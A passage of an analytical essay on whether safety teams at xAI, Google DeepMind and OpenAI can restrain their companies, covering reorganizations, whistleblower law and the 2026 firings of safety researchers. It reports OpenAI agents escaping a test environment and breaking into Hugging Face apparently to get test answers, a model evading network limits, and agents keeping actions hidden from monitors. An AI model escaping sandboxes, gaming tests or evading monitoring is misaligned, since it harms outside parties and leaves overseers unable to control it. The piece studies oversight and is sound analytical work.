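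The founders' departures are much weaker evidence. Half of the 12 co-founders had left by mid-February 2026, and only two remained a month later (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Musk said some people left in a reorganization meant to "improve speed of execution" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). SpaceX had also just bought the company, which left employees with valuable shares and more freedom to start something of their own. One former employee complained publicly that every AI company was building the same thing, and several others were founding start-ups.

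Jimmy Ba's departure matters more for safety staff than the others. He had led both research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*), and he thanked Musk when he left. Whatever his reasons, xAI lost a founder who could have supported its safety staff in a dispute.

xAI's frameworks and its former employees' accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that binding rules strengthen safety teams. The company brought its documents closer to the law in December and June, and its safety team reportedly collapsed between those dates. In the leverage inequality, *s* (the share of a legal loss that safety staff can avert) may have been small because managers thought a well-written framework would satisfy regulators. They could turn out to be wrong, since SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

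### Google DeepMind's framework and the late model card

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The framework defined critical capability levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company strengthened it in February 2025 with more detailed security recommendations and a plan for models that might deliberately undermine human control. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models.

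The February version also contained an escape clause, under which Google DeepMind's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic included similar clauses, so all three companies were evidently worried about their competitors' behavior.

Google DeepMind's framework is clearer than xAI's about who can stop a launch. Once a model reaches a critical level, a corporate governance body must find the case for the model's safety adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named several such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. This could amount to a real veto, but there is too little evidence to judge whether it works. There is no public case in which one of these bodies refused a model, and outsiders can't tell how much say safety researchers have on them compared with executives.

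The best-known dispute over a Google launch concerned the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and published the six-page card 22 days later, on 16 April. Critics found the card too sparse to show what the tests had covered. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental, although anyone could use it.

In August *TIME* reported that 60 British legislators had signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. They argued that calling a public model experimental did not release Google from its obligations. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models.

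The late model card shows that managers at Google DeepMind could launch Gemini before the safety documentation was ready, and that the Seoul promise gave nobody the means to stop them. It doesn't prove that the company tested Gemini late or ignored its testers. Google has since signed the EU Code, under which the AI Office should normally receive a report by the time a model goes on sale.

### The Pentagon contract

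Google DeepMind employees have had more public disputes with management over military work than over model launches. In May 2024 about 200 of them, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, according to The Verge's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. On 4 February 2025, the day Google DeepMind published its stronger safety framework, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement.

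Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the company's deal with the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay for the newsletter Transformer, he describes drafting 25 pages of contract terms and oversight procedures that would have kept Google's AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees did a first review, and Turner says the senior staff never replied.

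More than 100 other employees urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to refuse any deal that crossed those lines, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* reported on 27 April 2026 that hundreds had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. That week Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its models in classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose". Turner learned of the contract from a Signal group late at night and left the company in June.

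Turner knows first-hand what happened to his proposal, and his account is specific enough for Google to contradict. His claims about senior colleagues are less certain. He writes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, but he is guessing that Dean did not threaten to. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner also concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

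The episode shows that staff could not get binding limits on how a powerful customer uses Google's models. It doesn't show whether they can stop Google DeepMind from releasing a dangerous model, which is a separate decision under the company's framework. The political pressure was also unusual, because Google's managers had just seen the government punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Keeping the limits therefore carried the added cost, *q* × *G*, that Anthropic had faced, and staff opposition would have had to outweigh both that cost and the value of the contract.

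Google employees also had less bargaining power than in 2018, when protests helped end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. In May, British staff at Google DeepMind voted to seek a union. It could be the first at a frontier AI company, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). After his failure, Turner no longer trusts well-placed individuals to hold firm. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that companies can't quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

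## OpenAI's safety teams in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety staff after the 2024 election. Between April 2025 and August 2026, it divided its Preparedness work among several teams, hired a new leader for it, reportedly divided it again, closed a team called Mission Alignment and put its other safety teams under a research executive. In August and September 2026, however, the company twice stopped training its most capable models, restricted the most dangerous abilities of one model and withheld another. Safety concerns clearly influenced some of the company's decisions by then, but it is less clear that its safety teams raised those concerns.

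### Three heads of Preparedness

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness from Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 and led it for about eight months. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, because he wanted to write code again after 11 years. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he had helped prepare the new version of the company's safety framework. Nothing in his announcement suggests that he had lost a dispute.

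OpenAI divided the work among several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had chaired for about two months. According to the spokesperson, she was in charge of deciding which safeguards a model needed, based on its test results. That was a lot of responsibility for one member of the safety staff, but the company's leaders could still reject the group's recommendations. The chair was to change every year, which OpenAI presented as a way to combine experience with fresh views. But this leaves each chair little time to build the personal relationships that ethics staff told Ali and colleagues they relied on.

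In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. Altman said the job was to "prepare for and mitigate" severe risks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. State and European rules may have influenced the decision, since California's SB 53 had taken effect in January and the European duties already applied. Fear of a federal rule is an unlikely reason because the White House was then fighting state AI laws.

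None of OpenAI's three heads of Preparedness stayed in the job for a year. Mądry held it for about nine months and Scandinaro for about five.

### What Mission Alignment did

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team since September 2024, became the company's "chief futurist". Platformer described the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called the team the successor to Superalignment, which would make it an alignment research team.

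Platformer's description is more convincing. Altman announced Mission Alignment four months after Superalignment closed, and its seven members could hardly have replaced the older team's roughly 25. If Platformer is right, closing Mission Alignment removed a group that spoke up for the mission inside the company but did not reduce OpenAI's ability to test its models. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the power of safety researchers.

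### Safety teams move under research

The safety teams' reporting line changed at least once in 2026 and perhaps twice. In the spring Altman handed direct oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, to concentrate on raising money and building data centers, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Chen's announcement of the July reorganization.

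On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research organizations. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the role, and Saachi Jain would take over as interim head. There is no public evidence that Heidecke left in protest.

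According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He promised safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had found that early involvement helps. Glaese had also been head of alignment, so the safety teams were now under someone who knew their work.

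Critics of the merger argue that a team inside the research organization has less power to delay or block a product. Glaese is responsible for both the progress and the safety of models, and when the two conflict she has to overrule part of her own organization. She also cannot be the independent risk executive that the EU Code of Practice expects large companies to have.

Wired reported the merger on 10 July, the day after the agents' first recorded actions in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the merger was not a response to it.

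### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff on other teams responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The company had called the change "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

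OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The company gave ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) the same statement. TNW added the denial to its article and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

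The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Both describe separate leaders for separate risks, and neither puts Scandinaro in charge of them all. They differ on whether that arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI's answer addresses the objection that nobody was left with an overview of every catastrophic risk, because Jain would have it, but not the objection about independence, since Jain reports to Glaese.

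TNW gave a reasonable argument for the change, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. But a single team is also easier to hold responsible afterwards. Testing continued, and on 1 September OpenAI published the results of a long preparedness evaluation of its GPT-6 Astra model, which included automated benchmarks and expert assessments. The specialists reached an inconvenient conclusion, so they had evidently kept enough resources to do so.

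More people who had worked under the earlier structure were leaving. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Agarwal left in July and that Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August. One source told Axios that the summer's departures were an overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders. The source may not have been referring to safety staff, since the heads of revenue and operations were leaving at the same time.

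### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on those models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the test answers. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' material.

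No person had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. It called the episode a "warning shot".

OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It is unclear whether the researchers had asked for this monitoring before July and managers had refused or ignored them, or whether the researchers recognized its importance only after the attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, which left out some training and test runs in which models used tools, but it did not say whether anyone had objected.

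### Why OpenAI stopped or limited its models

OpenAI made four costly decisions over the next ten weeks.

| Decision in 2026 | What came before it | Legal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, disclosed on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | 42 state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and EU fines become possible on 2 August |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra in September | Tests of Astra's cyber abilities | The same, and Alabama is investigating the attack |
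| 11-day pause from 20 September | A model in training gets around its network restrictions | The same |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, reported in late September | Internal tests of the model's behavior | The same, and California opens an investigation that month |

The attack is the simplest explanation for the first pause, in August, because executives who had just read about it did not need a powerful safety team to persuade them to act. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume gradually. It also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

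**Astra's restricted release.** Testers had more influence in this case. On 6 August, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

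Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack alone can't explain why OpenAI restricted this model. In September, OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI accepted that the limits would also hinder legitimate security work. The attack better explains the separate delay of a few weeks in Astra's release, because "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

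Safety tests also helped OpenAI justify the launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a simulation based on the July attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Managers had a commercial reason to welcome that result. There is no public case in which staff wanted to hold Astra back and managers wanted to release it, which would be a fair test of the staff's authority.

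**The September pause.** An incident prompted this pause too, but by then OpenAI had given staff new authority to pause activity. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the clearest formal authority OpenAI gave safety staff in 2026, but they share it with researchers, and it covers dangerous behavior during a run, not the decision to launch a model.

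The rule may not have worked as written on 20 September. California alleges that OpenAI detected the model's escape within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI had aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so staff should have stopped a run within about an hour of a top-priority detection. It isn't public whether this detection received top priority. In November, a post listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page announced Control Room as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

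During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

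OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the most promising evidence of staff authority. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The people who ran those tests had produced a result that stopped a launch. On 26 October, OpenAI published a system-card addendum for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which suggests that it had judged Astra unsafe rather than holding back all its models.

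Still, the report appeared during the September pause, when OpenAI had already stopped frontier training and at least one state was investigating it. A release that led to another break-in would have been very hard to defend in court or to investors. The same test result might have had less effect in the spring.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers. If a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI spends on running models were subject to monitoring, the monitors would add 4% to the total. The company once promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power for research on controlling future models, whereas the new monitoring watches current ones. Courts, customers and regulators can understand this kind of work, which may be why the company was willing to fund it.

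### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after all four decisions. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, had subpoenaed the company on 30 September. His suit in San Francisco Superior Court accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. No court had ruled on either claim by late November, when Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

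In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". He alleges that the company broke its own policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also accuses it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety (OpenAI had fired three researchers the month before). If he proves that OpenAI ignored its own policies, its safety staff had less power in practice than they had on paper.

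The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that these are losses of control the company itself reported, not confirmed attacks. The total could include minor cases. It also depends on how hard OpenAI looked, so a company with worse monitoring might report fewer. Bonta says he can't tell how serious the incidents were because OpenAI has refused to give him detailed information.

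OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. NPR noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems. But those disclosures do not address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests.

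The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. For 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue for a company earning $40 billion a year. It would be much higher if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the court to make the company give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change practices could matter most to safety staff, especially if it required particular tests or monitoring that only they could provide.

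OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors on the day of the suit. The company linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which ITPro took as an admission that political pressure had forced it to sign. But thezvi wrote that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, and complained that the company no longer mentioned Altman's stronger promise of September. METR's part of the program covers alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, the kind of work the company had paused in August.

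### Fewer separate teams, more caution

OpenAI's safety teams were ceasing to be separate teams in the same months that the company was stopping models on safety grounds. OpenAI has not said who made the decisions to stop them. It could argue that the merger worked as Chen had promised and that safety researchers won these disputes because they were closer to the decisions. But Glaese had been in charge for only a few weeks when the August pause began, and both training pauses followed incidents that would have alarmed any executive.

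A better explanation for Astra is that the Preparedness team's rules remained in force after the team lost its independence. The framework's critical level dated from Mądry's time as head of the team, and testers could still apply it in August 2026. Managers who ignored it would have broken a public promise weeks after a public disaster, while state investigators were watching. Staff authority, the incident and legal exposure probably reinforced one another, and their separate effects can't be determined from the available evidence.

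Rules are easier to change when no separate team is responsible for defending them. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. If the new version gives a named safety official the power to stop a training run or a launch, OpenAI may remain as cautious as it was in 2026 even after the attack is forgotten. California's suit could provide better evidence about the past, because Bonta can ask the court for internal messages. The most useful messages would be any request for wider monitoring before July 2026 and a reply showing who turned it down.

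## Whistleblower laws and staff who speak up

A legal right to report danger can strengthen a safety team even if nobody on the team uses it. A manager who overrules a tester normally expects the decision to stay inside the company. If the tester can take her results to the state attorney general without losing her job, the manager has to think about how the decision would look to an investigator.

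In the leverage inequality, the legal cost of ignoring a safety team is *p* × *s* × *L*, which assumes that officials find out when a company breaks a rule. If they find out only with probability *d*, the cost falls to *p* × *d* × *s* × *L*. Suppose a rule is already in force, breaking it would cost a company $100 million in penalties, lawsuits and lost customers, and the safety team's work would prevent the whole loss. With a 5% chance of discovery, listening to the team saves an expected $5 million, too little to justify a delay that costs $20 million. With a 40% chance, it saves an expected $40 million, which is enough to justify the delay.

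Whistleblower protection raises *d*, but managers can lower *d* again by showing test results to fewer people, keeping their reasons out of writing or investigating staff who talk to outsiders. If the protection is weak, safety staff may end up knowing less than they did before the law passed.

### Equity and silence in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake. Vox published the terms on 17 May, the day OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. Within a week, the company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released former employees from the promise, except where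 the agreement bound both sides.

Current OpenAI staff had few safe ways to complain. The law firm investigating Altman's dismissal had given employees no confidential way to share what they knew, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All the current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

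- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of a company over AI risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed

The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

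In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which forbids companies to obstruct reports of possible securities violations. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. The SEC could object to such agreements, but it had no rules on model safety.

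Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for OpenAI's decision to give up its non-disparagement terms during the momentum period. The speed of the decision supports them, since it came within days of the Vox article. SB 1047, which contained whistleblower protections, was then before the California senate and still months from a final vote.

### Who and what SB 53 protects

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has given whistleblower protections to AI employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Labor Code section 1107.1). That should include most people who test frontier models or build safeguards, but an engineer on a product team who notices a danger may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened protections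 that critics wanted.

An employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that what the company is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

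The second ground for protection is that the company has violated SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues criticize the law for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, but this ground has no such threshold and may prove more useful. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a tester who sees her company skip a test its framework promises can report a violation without estimating how many people might die. Unfortunately, this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

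The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. A safety researcher can therefore get a concern to the board without persuading her manager, which few safety teams could do before. But the company still investigates itself, and on a team of seven people, others may soon work out who made the report.

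An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for a temporary order against the company and recover attorney's fees if she wins. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps the employee because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

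### Federal, European and other state laws

Other laws and proposals protect more people or more kinds of warning than SB 53.

| Law | Whom it protects | Subject of a protected report | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
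| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws, violations of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Pending |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and some contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
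| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Has covered such dangers since January 2025 |

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025, while the federal government was retreating from AI regulation. It would bar companies from using arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of court. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce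 it.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with the attack on Hugging Face. They say it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had realized beforehand that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body. Under SB 53, she would have needed reason to expect a catastrophe or a breach of the company's framework, while under Grassley's bill she would have needed only a reasonable belief that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

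The EU directive is less demanding in that it can protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. Like SB 53, it makes the employer justify a dismissal. But member states apply it through their own employment laws, so a researcher in San Francisco could report to the EU's AI Office and still have no European protection against being fired. The Code of Practice lists non-retaliation only as an indicator of a healthy risk culture.

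New York's main protection for AI staff comes from its general labor law, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as an exception among the states. Illinois has had a similar standard since it amended its own general law. Both laws offer little protection to safety teams that work in California.

### Why OpenAI says it fired three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal reported that Korbak belonged to OpenAI's safety team and the other two worked on alignment. OpenAI had fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks. By the time of the 2026 firings, a state whistleblower law was in force.

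The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check the reasoning a model writes down as it works for signs of misbehavior. In the summer of 2026 they worried that companies would adopt designs that do more of this reasoning out of sight. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies to rule out such designs. Balesni shared it on an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, then wrote a similar proposal with several colleagues. He says he discussed the new proposal with a board member and a senior executive and, with OpenAI's authorization, showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

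Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He told colleagues he feared METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, who ran research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked to see their personal phones. They found that some had set Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later the company fired all three researchers. The three deny being the source of the article or sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

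Each of the three gives a different account of what OpenAI told them:

- Korbak says he heard, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026).
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
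- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's inbox. She told Financial Express' readers, through a post it quoted, that the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. Its spokeswoman told the *Journal* that Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

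Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting the design of its newest model, and deleted messages would make a leak investigator suspicious. But the company has not publicly identified a document or secret that any of the three passed on. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing that the cause was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" and lack of sleep. A botched leak inquiry might be unfair, but it would not by itself be retaliation under SB 53.

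### How SB 53 would apply to the firings

By early November, no news report had mentioned a legal claim by any of the three. They may still be preparing one, since California generally allows three years to sue over a right created by statute. They may also have brought one in private arbitration, which could leave no public record.

Korbak and Balesni could probably show that SB 53 covered them, because both had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Whether it covered Wang would depend on her duties. Alignment research deals with the causes of a loss of control, but a court could decide that such research is too far removed from managing the risk of incidents.

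*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 20 House Democrats in a letter that called the three "apparent whistleblowers". But their protection under SB 53 would depend heavily on whom they told. The law does not list METR or Greenblatt among the people to whom employees may report, so it is least likely to protect the conversations that OpenAI objected to. The researchers would do better to rely on what they told people inside the company. Balesni's discussions with a board member and an executive look promising, as do the monitoring concerns that Korbak says he had raised for months.

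They would also have to show that those internal warnings contained information the statute protects. A proposal to avoid opaque designs across the industry is a research recommendation, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it revealed no specific danger from the company's activities. The researchers could answer that the statute lists a model evading control as a catastrophic risk, and that hidden reasoning makes such evasion harder to detect. Evidence that Astra's design broke a promise in OpenAI's published framework would help them more, because they could then rely on the violation alone.

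If they got that far and showed that their warnings had contributed to the firings, OpenAI would need much better evidence than its public statements that it would have fired each of them anyway. The employees it questioned but kept would be a useful comparison. Signal use would be a poor explanation for the firings if some of those employees had also set messages to disappear, but a stronger one if they had used only approved channels.

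An earlier dismissal shows a gap in SB 53. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, she would probably need another law, because harm to children using a chatbot would not easily fit SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

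### The warnings before the attack

Casar's letter also describes warnings that fit SB 53 better than anything known about the three researchers. Citing *The New York Times*, it says two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule.

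If this is right, staff had asked for better monitoring before July and managers had turned them down for commercial reasons. OpenAI's later work suggests the request was important. On the day of Casar's letter, the company said that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

The two employees had raised their concern with people who could act on it, as SB 53 allows. They could have gone to the attorney general next if they had reasonable cause to believe that the gap created a catastrophic danger or violated OpenAI's published framework. There is no public sign that either of them did, or that the executives worried that they might. The law was in force for at least part of the period before the attack, but the launch schedule seems to have mattered more.

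### A resignation and a letter

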